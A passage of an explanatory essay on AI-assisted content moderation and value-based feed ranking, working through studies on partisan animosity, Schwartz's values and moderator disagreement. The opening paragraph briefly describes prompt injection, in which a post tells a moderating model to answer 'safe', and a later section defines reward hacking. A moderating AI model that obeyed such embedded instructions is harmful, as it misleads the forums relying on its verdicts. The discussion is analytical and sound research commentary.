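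Neumann and colleagues also doubt that a prompt gives an operator firm control. The company that built the model has its own instructions, which take priority over the forum's. A post can also contain instructions, such as a sentence telling the model to answer "safe". OpenAI tested its models on hidden commands of this kind, though in chat rather than moderation. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 73% of them and the smaller 51%. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators, since a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

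They argue that volunteers would lose expertise but don't measure the loss, so its size is unknown. It probably depends on which cases the model takes over. Volunteers learn little from deleting the hundredth copy of an advertisement, and a model that removed such posts might leave them more time for difficult ones. A forum that let the model decide on the Harbour Party post would hand over the kind of case its members most need to discuss.

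### What a written prompt offers

One advantage of policy-as-prompt over a trained classifier is that people can read the rule. A member of the town forum who thinks insults to party voters should stay up can point to the sentence that prohibits them and propose another, which is impossible when the standard exists only in a model's weights. This works only if the forum publishes the whole prompt. Some moderators prefer to keep theirs secret so that users can't word posts to evade it, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow.

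Fast revision could support deliberation instead of replacing it. OpenAI's guide recommends testing a new policy on sample content before adopting it. The forum could run both definitions of "demean" on last month's posts and ask members to discuss only the posts that get different verdicts. Members would still argue about real cases, and they would see how each wording affects verdicts before choosing one. The same speed makes it easy to change the rules without telling anyone, just as Jigsaw changed Perspective without a changelog. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every edit and the reason for it. They admit that it is hard to decide which edits to record, since even a punctuation change can alter verdicts.

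One model can also serve communities with different rules. A satire forum and a town forum could use the same software with different prompts, and neither would have to pay for thousands of labels. Writing a good prompt still takes skill, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) concedes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on topics such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and urged developers to adapt them to their own users. A small forum with no policy staff may paste them in unchanged. Palla and colleagues worry about this kind of uniformity, and compare it to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, under which local American stations conformed to one mainstream standard.

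## Can a social value be turned into a score that an algorithm uses?

A feed full of contempt for the other party might turn people against their neighbours even if every post follows the platform's rules. Bernstein and colleagues point out that moderation mostly deals with violations serious enough to remove. They propose scoring posts for their effect on something a whole society values, such as democracy, well-being or community ties, and using that score in the algorithm alongside its predictions of replies and shares.

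They think today's feeds don't reliably serve even the individual enjoyment that those feeds favour. Americans generally value positive emotions and post more positive than negative content, yet angry or frightening posts influence them more. Platforms have tried to correct for such effects one at a time. For example, Facebook tested downranking posts that its users had called "bad for the world", then dropped the change because people used Facebook less.

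Bernstein and colleagues think social science offers something more systematic. Researchers have spent decades defining concepts such as partisan animosity and testing ways to measure them. A concept with a definition and a tested measure is called a construct, and many constructs come with a codebook, the written instructions that tell human raters how to score a text. Bernstein and colleagues argue that these instructions are now precise enough for a language model to follow. Their method has four steps:

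1. Choose a construct that measures the value.
2. Turn its survey questions or codebook into a model, for example by writing a prompt.
3. Check the model's scores against those of human raters.
4. Put the scores into the algorithm.

A societal objective function scores each post by its effect on a social value, and an algorithm uses that score to rank or remove posts.

### From people's attitudes to posts

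Jia, Lam and colleagues carried out all four steps in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). They chose a construct called antidemocratic attitudes, which other researchers had recently used to test 25 interventions on 32,059 people. Its eight variables are dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to working with the other party, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and scepticism about facts that favour that side.

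The original survey measures people's attitudes, for example by asking whether their party should refuse to accept an election it loses. Jia and colleagues needed to score posts, so they asked how far each post would promote the attitude in its audience. Two members of the team wrote a codebook and rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each of eight variables, giving every post a total between 8 and 24. While writing the codebook, they added some new factors, including "emotion or exaggeration", which appears in the instructions for all eight variables.

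The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 for the total. Their agreement does not establish whether an emotional post makes readers less democratic, which would take an experiment on readers.

### The prompt for partisan violence

To automate the ratings, Jia and colleagues wrote a prompt for each variable and gave it to the language model GPT-4. Bernstein and colleagues print the one for "support for partisan violence" as their example. It defines this as "willingness to use violent tactics against outpartisans", meaning supporters of the other party, and asks the model to look for three factors. These are support for partisan violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. The scoring rules work out as follows:

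| Supports violence? | Name-calling, or emotion and exaggeration? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Neither | 1 |
| No | One or both | 2 |
| Yes | Neither | None assigned |
| Yes | Only one | None assigned |
| Yes | Both | 3 |

"Harbour Party voters are parasites" gets a 2 for support for violence, even though it mentions no violence, because "parasites" is name-calling. With "Run them out of town" added, it gets a 3 if the model takes the phrase literally. Suppose someone else on the forum writes, "If the Harbour Party wins, members should keep its councillors out of the town hall, by force if necessary." This post endorses violence without insults or exaggeration, and the prompt has no score for it. GPT-4 still has to give a number, which depends on its training, as it does wherever a written rule has a gap.

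Adding a line to the prompt would fix this gap, but its cause is harder to fix. Insults and exaggeration often accompany support for violence and are easy to spot, so they became part of its definition. Bernstein and colleagues warn that any measure of a value leaves a gap between the value and what stands in for it. Here that happens in three steps, because eight attitudes stand in for a healthy democracy, features of posts stand in for the attitudes, and a few lines of scoring rules stand in for the features.

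Adding up the eight scores widens the gap. The prompts for general distrust and for opposition to cooperation look for exactly the same things, emotion and any name-calling or words that reduce trust, so the total counts them twice. Suppose a Harbour Party voter writes, "Their thugs followed me home AGAIN and the police did nothing. Disgraceful!" Applied literally, the eight prompts give this complaint a total of about 19. The calm call to keep councillors out by force gets about 14, even if the model assigns a 3 to each of the two scores the prompts leave open, violence and undemocratic practices. A feed sorted by the total would rank the victim's complaint below the call for force.

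GPT-4 might not be so literal. Jia and colleagues also recognise the danger, writing that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. They propose balancing several values against one another, but that doesn't help if the scoring for one of them doesn't distinguish anger from hostility to democracy.

### Do the model's scores match people's?

Jia and colleagues used 205 of the rated posts to refine the prompts and another 200 to test them. In the test, GPT-4's total scores matched the human raters' well for the purpose of sorting a feed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.75, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, and the totals differed by 1.2 points on average.

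The match was much worse on some individual variables. Alpha between GPT-4 and the raters was 0.81 for partisan animosity but −0.09 for support for undemocratic practices, slightly worse than chance. Jia and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the rarity of other scores, since the raters gave 99% of the test posts a 1 on that variable. Rarity lowers alpha, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 gave a different score from the raters on more than a quarter of the posts.

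A likelier explanation is that GPT-4 followed the written rule and the raters didn't. The rule gives a 2 to any post with name-calling or emotion, even if the post supports nothing undemocratic. The rule for violence is worded the same way, and GPT-4 matched the raters on 90% of posts for that variable, so the raters presumably gave 2s for insults when scoring violence but not when scoring this variable. A newer model would probably follow the prompts more closely than the GPT-4 of early 2023, and might then disagree with the raters even more.

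### A feed built for an experiment

A crude score can still be useful, and Jia and colleagues tested whether this one improves a feed. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups spent an average of about seven minutes reading 60 political posts on a mock site called PolitiFeed, and the seventh saw no feed. Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers reversed the scale, so a higher number means more animosity.

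| Feed | Average animosity |
|---|---|
| Most likes, shares and comments first | 78.7 |
| Balanced between left and right | 77.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts blurred behind a warning | 75.0 |
| Antidemocratic posts removed and replaced | 74.4 |
| Newest first | 73.6 |
| Antidemocratic posts downranked | 73.3 |
| No feed | 70.1 |

Jia and colleagues measured the size of these differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. People who read the downranked feed averaged 5.4 points less animosity than those who read the engagement feed. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 21.5, so d is 5.4 ÷ 21.5, or 0.25. For the feed with removals, d was 0.20, and both effects are small. A randomly chosen reader of the downranked feed will show less animosity than a randomly chosen reader of the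 engagement feed about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed made no difference.

With 21 possible comparisons between seven groups, about one will look significant by chance. Jia and colleagues say they corrected for this, but the significance levels they list for the first experiment appear to be uncorrected, so their repeat of the experiment is important. In June 2023, they recruited 558 new participants and compared the engagement feed with two downranked feeds, one using human ratings and the other GPT-4's. The human version reduced animosity by d = 0.27 and the GPT-4 version by d = 0.25, so GPT-4 could replace the raters, at least for this outcome.

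Sorting posts by date reduced animosity about as well as downranking them with eight carefully written ratings, and showing people no feed at all worked at least as well as either. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by engagement may be the main problem. They defend their method by arguing that platforms want to curate feeds and that it lets them do so without the extra animosity. That argument is fair, but it is much narrower than the claim that the score makes a feed good for democracy. Support for undemocratic practices, which is closer to what the construct is named for, did not change in any group. The reduction in animosity also came mainly from people with weak party loyalties.

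Participants spent about as long on the downranked feed as on the engagement feed and were at least as satisfied with it. But they had signed up to read 60 posts for a survey, so this is weak evidence about whether they would keep coming back to it.

The researchers also asked participants whether the site had threatened users' freedom of expression or tried to manipulate them. Readers of the downranked feed and the feed with removals were no more worried than readers of the engagement feed. Readers who saw warnings were much more worried (d = 0.72). But the warnings were the only change participants could see. Nobody told the other groups that posts had moved or disappeared, so their answers don't show that they would have accepted these changes.

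### Ten days on X

Several of the same researchers then tested the method on X, without the company's involvement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, published in *Science* in November 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and could reorder it before they saw it. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then reordered the feeds of those in the treatment groups for the next seven.

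An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the scoring. A small classifier picked out political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each, one for every variable. The extension acted on a post if at least four answers were yes.

These questions dropped the rules about name-calling and exaggeration, so a calm call for force now counts as support for violence. The requirement of four factors created a different problem. Support for violence, for undemocratic practices and for undemocratic candidates tended to occur together, but a post could express all three of these gravest attitudes without being moved down. A merely hostile post was moved down because partisan animosity, general distrust, social distance and biased treatment of facts also tended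 to occur together, which met the requirement.

The position of the Harbour Party post could depend on one idiom. If the model detects animosity, social distance and opposition to cooperation, the post has three factors and stays where it is. If the model also classifies "run them out of town" as support for violence, the post has four factors and moves down. The extension multiplied a post's position by its number of factors and by ten, so the fifth post in a feed, with four factors, would drop 200 places, which is more than the 158 posts that participants looked at per day on average.

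In one half of the experiment, 727 people saw either their normal feed or one with these posts pushed down. By the end, those with the changed feed rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. In the other half, 529 people saw either their normal feed or one with about 11 extra hostile posts a day near the top. The extra posts made ratings 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.8. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the posts were further down, but the final survey showed no detectable difference in emotions.

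This is much stronger evidence than the mock site provided, because participants used their own accounts during a real campaign and mostly noticed nothing. The effect also reversed when the researchers reversed the change, so the two halves support each other. The size of the effect is uncertain because both intervals run from almost nothing to more than four degrees. If individual ratings vary as much as they did on PolitiFeed, two degrees is an effect size (d) of about 0.1, less than half the effect in the laboratory.

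Piccardi and colleagues say that two degrees equals about three years of growth in American partisan animosity. This gives a sense of scale, but it compares a feeling measured the day after the experiment with a lasting change across a whole country. Beckwith notes in a summary, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, that nobody knows whether the effect persists.

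The researchers had also planned to test the other seven attitudes, including support for violence and undemocratic practices, but none changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. In both the laboratory and the field, a score built from eight antidemocratic attitudes clearly affected only how warmly people felt towards the other party's supporters.

The paper also reports no significant effect on engagement. People with the calmer feed spent 42 minutes a day on X, against 47 for the comparison group, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.10). But the researchers chose their sample size to detect changes in warmth, and a company that sells advertising would want to rule out a 10% loss before adopting the change.

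### Longer tests and simpler feeds

A later project, also run during the 2024 campaign, tested several alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. In the pooled results, they reduced an index of polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. According to the Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, every algorithm had an estimated effect of reducing polarization, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. One of these two algorithms inserted news posts from 95 credible and politically varied sources. The other demoted toxic posts and promoted "bridging" posts, which appeal to people on both sides.

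Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that the study's title oversells the result, because people spent less time on two of the three platforms. The changes in time spent were all under half a minute a day. Stafford also argues that small effects matter, since a platform's ranking is permanent and its effects could build up. The six-month study gives little sign of that so far, since its effect was smaller than the one Piccardi and colleagues found in seven days. But the two studies used different algorithms, platforms and outcome measures, so they can't settle whether effects build up or fade.

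Other recent experiments are relevant to whether a feed needs a societal score at all. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction, which supports Bernstein and colleagues' premise that the existing algorithm isn't neutral. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 election, in which engagement ranking increased moral outrage. A chronological feed and a feed that mixed more and less extreme posts both showed people less contentious content.

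These results fit what Jia and colleagues found on PolitiFeed. Much of the benefit may come from no longer ranking by engagement, whatever replaces it. However, a large study on Facebook during the 2020 election found little evidence that a chronological feed changed how people felt about the other party. Jia and colleagues suggest that their feed had an effect because it contained only political posts, which make up only a few per cent of an ordinary feed. Piccardi and colleagues compared the societal score only with X's usual ranking. Comparing it with a chronological feed on a real platform would show what the score adds.

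### Where the evidence stops

All participants in the laboratory and browser-extension experiments supported one of two American parties, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political. The construct also requires two sides. Where six parties form shifting coalitions, "the other party" has no clear meaning, and researchers would need to develop and test a different measure.

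Reducing partisan animosity is also an unusually easy value to defend, since more than 80% of both Democrats and Republicans say they worry about the country's growing divisions. But more warmth isn't always better. If a party's leaders refuse to accept an election defeat, a voter who then feels colder towards the party is arguably defending democracy, yet this counts as harm on the thermometer. People who agree on the value can still disagree about when coldness is deserved. When people disagree about the value itself, a well-tested scale could measure it precisely but wouldn't give anyone a reason to accept it, so someone would still have to decide whether the algorithm should promote it.

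The experiments also couldn't show what happens once people know their posts are being scored. People who write for an audience watch what spreads and adjust. Suppose that 100 posts a week on a forum endorse violence, 80 of them with insults and 20 calmly. If the score detects only the insulting ones, the forum downranks 80 posts. If half of the people who wrote those posts learn to leave out the insults, the forum downranks only 40 the next week. The average score has improved, but the forum still carries 100 posts endorsing violence, 60 of them at full reach.

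Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a system does well on a measure without achieving the measure's purpose. This can happen even with good intentions, as Bernstein and colleagues show with Facebook's attempt to promote "meaningful" interactions between friends. Facebook measured these with a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, and ranking by that count increased the spread of misinformation. A team that ranks by a societal score therefore needs to keep measuring the outcome separately, by surveying users, and to reread the posts that rank highest. Jia and colleagues also recommend testing a feed based on human ratings with real users before automating it.

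### From ranking to removal

Piccardi and colleagues deliberately removed no posts. Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* quotes Jia, one of the lead researchers, as saying they were cautious because of "censorship concerns". For readers, however, the result differed only slightly from removal. Those with the calmer feed saw 91% fewer of the targeted posts than the comparison group, because few people scroll another 200 places. Removing the posts altogether would therefore probably have a similar effect on readers' feelings. The laboratory feed with removals also suggests this, though its results are harder to interpret because Jia and colleagues replaced the removed posts with pro-democratic ones.

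Authors can still link to a downranked post or show it to friends. These experiments measured the effects on readers, but not how authors felt about losing their audience.

The score also suits ranking better than removal. A feed has to put posts in some order, and an error of one or two points out of 24 moves a post only slightly up or down. Removal needs a cut-off, and the same error can determine whether a post near it is taken down. The formula for thresholds sets a cut-off by weighing wrongful removals against missed violations, but it requires the probability that a post broke a rule. A total of 16 isn't such a probability, and someone would have to define the violation before estimating one.

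Too many posts would qualify. Before the extension changed participants' feeds, a third of the political posts in them had at least four of the eight factors, and these posts made up about 11% of everything participants saw. By comparison, in the random day of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled, 0.7% were hateful. One factor covers posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument. The cut-off would also affect Republicans more, since 34% of the political posts in their feeds met it, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds.

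Individual variables are easier to adapt for moderation than the total score. A forum could reasonably ban support for violence, and a yes-or-no question about it works like any other policy prompt, provided the definition covers polite endorsements. But general distrust of other people is a poor reason to delete a post, even if a feed with less of it would be more pleasant to read.

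## How can an algorithm weigh values that conflict?

A forum that ranks hostile posts lower may also bury a Harbour Party voter's angry complaint about being followed home, because a hostility score doesn't measure fairness to the victim. The forum could add a fairness score, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each one. It can't avoid such trade-offs, because its feed has to put all posts in a single order.

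### Two trade-offs at Facebook

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen ties between friends and family and improve well-being. The company also had a commercial reason, since comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the point system from internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, ten significant comments earned a post 300 points, whether they were friendly or angry, while 200 likes earned it 200.

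The change did some of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments, and users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But it also rewarded anger. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party had increased the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Parties and publishers had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the change had unhealthy effects on politics and news.

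In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of predicted reshares and comments further down the sharing chain, but mainly for civic and health posts. Tests had shown that this limited the spread of false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but a memo recorded his condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." (MSI was the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions.)

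Facebook approved a weaker form of downranking for posts that users called "bad for the world", according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). The company dropped the first version, which demoted such posts strongly and led people to open Facebook less often. The approved version demoted more posts but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version did, but it did not reduce use.

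Values can also conflict when no company's income is at stake. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alternative feeds in the six-month experiment slightly reduced polarization but also slightly reduced users' self-reported positive experiences.

### Schwartz's circle of values

To manage such conflicts, a designer needs a list of values and some idea of which ones oppose each other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has worked on such a list for decades. He defines basic values as broad goals that guide people's lives in many situations and that each person ranks differently. His 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, lists 19 and arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible motivations and values on opposite sides conflict.

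The circle has four broad regions:

- Self-transcendence includes caring, tolerance and concern for equality.
- Self-enhancement, on the opposite side, includes achievement, power and wealth.
- Openness to change includes independent thought, novelty and pleasure.
- Conservation, opposite openness to change, includes tradition, security and obeying rules.

Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere feel a conflict between these opposites, such as tradition and pleasure. But the theory describes people's motives, so a single post can still express opposing values. For example, "For the first time in 200 years, a woman will lead the blessing of the boats" expresses both tradition and change.

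### Nineteen sliders

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed on this theory. The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and scores it from 0 to 6 on all 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), in steps of 0.25. The score of post i is

w · vᵢ = w₁vᵢ₁ + w₂vᵢ₂ + … + w₁₉vᵢ₁₉,

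where w holds the user's weights and vᵢ the post's 19 scores. The system puts the highest total first and keeps the platform's original order when two posts tie.

Suppose the town forum has two new posts. One says, "Our families have blessed the boats every spring for 200 years. Let's keep it going." The other says, "Don't vote Harbour just because your parents did. Read the manifestos and decide for yourself." A member gives independent thought a weight of 0.75, tradition 0.5 and everything else 0, then moves the tradition slider up one step.

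| Post | Tradition | Independent thought | Total with tradition at 0.5 | Total with tradition at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing the boats | 6 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Decide for yourself | 0 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

That one step reverses the order. A small labelling error could also change the order. If GPT-4o had given the boat post 5 for tradition instead of 6, the two posts would tie at 3.75.

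### How accurate are the value labels?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels on about 4,500 X posts with ratings from at least four people per post. GPT-4o was 0.95 points away from the raters' average, while a single rater was 1.07 points away from the average of the others, so by this measure the model estimates the typical opinion slightly better than one person does. It did worse than individual raters on three values. These are novelty, achievement and personal security in the paper's table, but the text lists pleasure instead of personal security.

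The typical opinion is a weak standard here, because the raters barely agreed. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts after some training. When two people's rankings of the 19 values in the same post were compared, the average rank correlation was 0.201. Between GPT-4o and a person it was 0.165, though this version of the model had no worked examples in its prompt. The measure is harsh, because two people who each see one faint value in a post, but not the same one, score about −0.05, and posts in which both see no values don't count as agreement.

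Some of this disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues therefore trained a model on the posts that people agreed about most, then adjusted its predictions to each person with 25 calibration questions. The correlation rose to 0.334. A feed could personalise the labels this way as well as the weights, so that "more caring" would mean more of what that user sees as caring.

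A feed has to put *posts* in the right order for a given value, and neither measure quite tests that. Asking people about the finished feed is a more direct test.

### Can people recognise their own feed?

In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 141 American users of X fill in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Each person then saw four pairs of unlabeled feeds made from their own X posts. One feed in each pair kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by one of the values the person had rated highest. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 90% for caring but 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

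In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves. They all saw 19 sliders but could move one, two, three, four, five or all of them, depending on their group. Each person adjusted the feed, then tried to pick it out in four comparisons that used other posts. Overall, they were right 63.4% of the time.

These percentages flatter the method, because a person who sees no difference still guesses right half the time. If people recognise the feed in a share k of comparisons and guess in the rest, they will be right in k + (1 − k)/2 of them. Solving for k gives these estimates:

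| How the feed was ranked | Right answers | Estimated share truly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One value chosen from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider moved by the user | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one slider moved | 61.5% | 23% |

The researchers compared one slider with several after looking at the data, which usually calls for caution, but an earlier pilot with 150 people had shown a similar drop. Recognition did not fall much further beyond two sliders. Part of the difficulty may be that X's feed already contains some of what people ask for. When 37 people with all 19 sliders compared their feed with a random shuffle, they were right 69% of the time, versus 61% for those who compared theirs with X's order.

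Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how far the new order departed from X's, using the 47 people who could move every slider. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06. Tau is the share of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both lists, minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so the lists agreed on about 53% of pairs. The paper concludes that today's algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The result supports a weaker claim, because a random shuffle would also have a tau of about zero. It shows that the feeds were different, and the recognition tests show that some of the difference was what users had asked for. Nobody measured whether people would keep choosing these feeds after a single session.

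On average, the new feeds contained more of all 19 values, including opposing ones, because posts that expressed many values replaced posts that expressed few. An algorithm can therefore raise one value without lowering its opposite, as long as the feed still has neutral posts to replace.

### A longer list

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) instead offered users as many values as possible. They collected 145 values from six existing lists, three from psychology and three about online platforms. They dropped those that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared together, which left 78. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values a user has chosen, and a browser extension reorders the user's X feed with the same kind of weighted sum. In a check on 12 of the values, the model agreed with people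 81% of the time about whether a post expressed the value at all.

Ten of 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a single list. In a larger study of 257 people, the length of the list changed the weights people chose. Participants who saw "equality" on a single list gave it an average weight of 0.50, but those with the full library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they could choose narrower values such as tolerance or compassion. A slider setting therefore depends partly on which other values are offered, so a platform shouldn't treat it as a measure of how much someone cares about equality. Overlapping values also distort a post's total score. If a user raises "helpful", "compassion" and "true friendship" to 0.5 each, a kind post can earn points for its kindness three times.

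Alexandria has no information about which values conflict, a gap that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues criticise. Their own formula doesn't use Schwartz's circle of values either. It adds up 19 separate products, and a user can set both tradition and independent thought to 1 without any warning. They acknowledge that separate sliders hid some of the conflicts. Schwartz's theory adds a short list of values with broad coverage and a map that a better interface could show to users. For example, the interface could warn users who raise two opposing values and show which posts each value would promote.

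Users' settings followed the circle only loosely. The correlation between the closeness of two values and the product of their weights had a magnitude of 0.15. The paper reports it as negative, which under its printed definition of distance would mean that people tended to give opposing values high weights together. Either the sign or the definition is therefore probably a mistake.

### Expressing a value and serving it

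All these scores measure what a post expresses. GPT-4o gives a 0 for tradition both to a post that attacks the boat blessing and to a post about seagulls, because the scale doesn't separate opposing a value from ignoring it. A user who turns tradition up will see neither, and a user who turns it down won't see more of the attacks. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) avoids this problem by asking annotators both how strongly a sentence expresses a value and whether the sentence supports or violates that value.

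A post may express a value without promoting it. For example, "Protect our children. Run Harbour Party voters out of town" expresses caring and concern for a safe society, so someone who raised the sliders for both values to get a kinder feed would see it near the top. To find out whether a feed promotes caring, researchers would have to measure how its readers treat other people, as the experiments on partisan animosity measured readers' feelings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test this.

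Users seem to distinguish between what they value and what they want to see in their feeds. In interviews for the same project, one participant who valued nature lowered its setting because posts about it on Twitter attracted the worst replies. Another raised the setting for achievement to see more posts about AI. These are reasonable ways to improve a feed, but a platform that treated the settings as votes on what society should value would misread both people.

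### Weighted sums and fixed limits

In a weighted sum, a gain on one value can offset a loss on another. That suits many choices, since most people would accept a bit more boasting in exchange for much more useful advice. It doesn't work for a ban on threats, because a high enough score on other values could outweigh a threat.

Suppose the forum adds a score for threats, also from 0 to 6, with a weight of −1. A member has set the weights for caring and societal security to 1. The post about protecting children scores 4 for caring, 6 for societal security and 6 for threat, so its total is 4 + 6 − 6 = 4. A neighbour's offer to drive people to the polls scores 3 for caring and 0 for everything else, so its total is 3 and it ranks below the threatening post.

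A heavier penalty would fix this example but could fail on other posts. The 19 values can add up to 19 × 6 = 114 points, which could outweigh any smaller penalty on a post with a threat score of 1. Even a large enough penalty would only move the threat to the bottom of the feed, not remove it.

With a fixed limit, the system first removes every post whose probability of breaking the rule reaches the threshold, then uses the weighted sum to order the rest. A high score for caring can't prevent the removal of a threat that reaches the threshold. The forum still has to weigh wrongful removals against missed violations when it sets the threshold. If it wants to spare people who quote a threat in order to report it, it should write that exception into the rule.

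Fixed limits work poorly for most values. A forum that treated politeness, accuracy and kindness all as limits would have little left to rank. The choice of which value to protect with a limit also matters. In both of its trade-offs, Facebook came close to treating engagement as the limit. It accepted reductions in false or harmful content as long as its measures of use did not suffer.

### What users can decide for themselves

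User-set weights let people with different values have different feeds, so the forum doesn't have to find one ranking for everyone. This works only when the person harmed by a post is the one who chose the setting.

Suppose someone posts a Harbour Party councillor's home address and urges people to visit at night. Even if the councillor and 950 of the forum's 1,000 members set a slider to hide the post, the other 50 will still see it. Those 50 may include the people most likely to go, and the councillor's setting doesn't protect against them.

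A forum can therefore ask who bears the harm and whether that person could avoid it through their own settings:

| Decision | Who bears the harm | Can each user decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing, boasting, amount of politics | Mostly the reader | Yes |
| Upsetting but lawful news images | Mostly the reader | Yes, with a warning by default |
| General insults to a party's voters | Readers, and voters whom others learn to despise | Only in part |
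| Scams and false voting dates | Readers who don't recognise the deception | No |
| Threats, private addresses, intimate images shared without consent | The person targeted | No |

The general insults are the hardest case. Members who dislike them can filter them out, but a member's feed can still affect how that member feels about other members. Piccardi and colleagues measured a shift of about two degrees in warmth, which is a weak reason to remove ordinary political rudeness for everyone but a better reason to limit how far anyone can turn hostility up.

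Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limits of this kind, such as keeping each value in a user's feed within a certain range of what other users see. They intend this to protect users from feeds that only confirm what they already believe, a risk that Kolluri and colleagues also raise. Somebody would still have to set the range, and members might reasonably want a say in it.

The forum could then leave "Harbour Party voters are parasites" to each member's settings. Before doing the same with "Run them out of town", it has to decide whether the comment is a threat, because threats cannot be left to those settings.

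## Can a system recognise the cases on which people disagree?

The forum could ask a person whether "Run them out of town" is a threat and let software deal with the spam. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) builds on a similar proposal by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, that automated tools handle the bulk of cases, "leaving the less obvious or more controversial identifications to human reviewers". Passing a post to a person is called escalation, and it works only if the software can identify controversial posts before anyone has looked at them.

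### Unsure models and divided people

A simple way to choose posts for escalation is to take those with scores near the middle of the scale. This finds posts that the model classifies with low confidence, but people may not disagree about them.

Suppose a forum member writes, "Councillor Webb goes in the stocks on Saturday. Bring wet sponges." Everyone in town knows about the charity fair, so no moderator would object. A model with no information about the fair might give the post a score of 0.5.

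A model can also be confident about a comment on which people disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) reports a comment that thanked someone for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain". A commercial model gave it a 96% probability of being toxic, but 59% of human raters had called it toxic.

Even a perfect classifier would have high confidence on some posts that divide people, because it learns to predict the majority label. If 60% of people think a post breaks the rule, the majority of a random panel of 101 would vote "violation" about 98% of the time. The classifier would therefore give that label a probability of about 98%, even though 40% of people disagree with it.

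### What Reddit moderators reversed

Moderation logs record where moderators overruled one another. For *The Gray Area* (2026), Alipour, Phadke and colleagues collected 4.3 million approvals and removals, covering 3.7 million comments in 24 Reddit communities over five years. They counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions. The paper describes this as one in seven cases, which is too high because every disputed case has at least two actions. These 578,251 actions can therefore come from at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of those in the logs. The true level of disagreement could still be higher, because at least five in six comments had only one recorded action, so no second moderator had recorded a decision that could conflict with the first.

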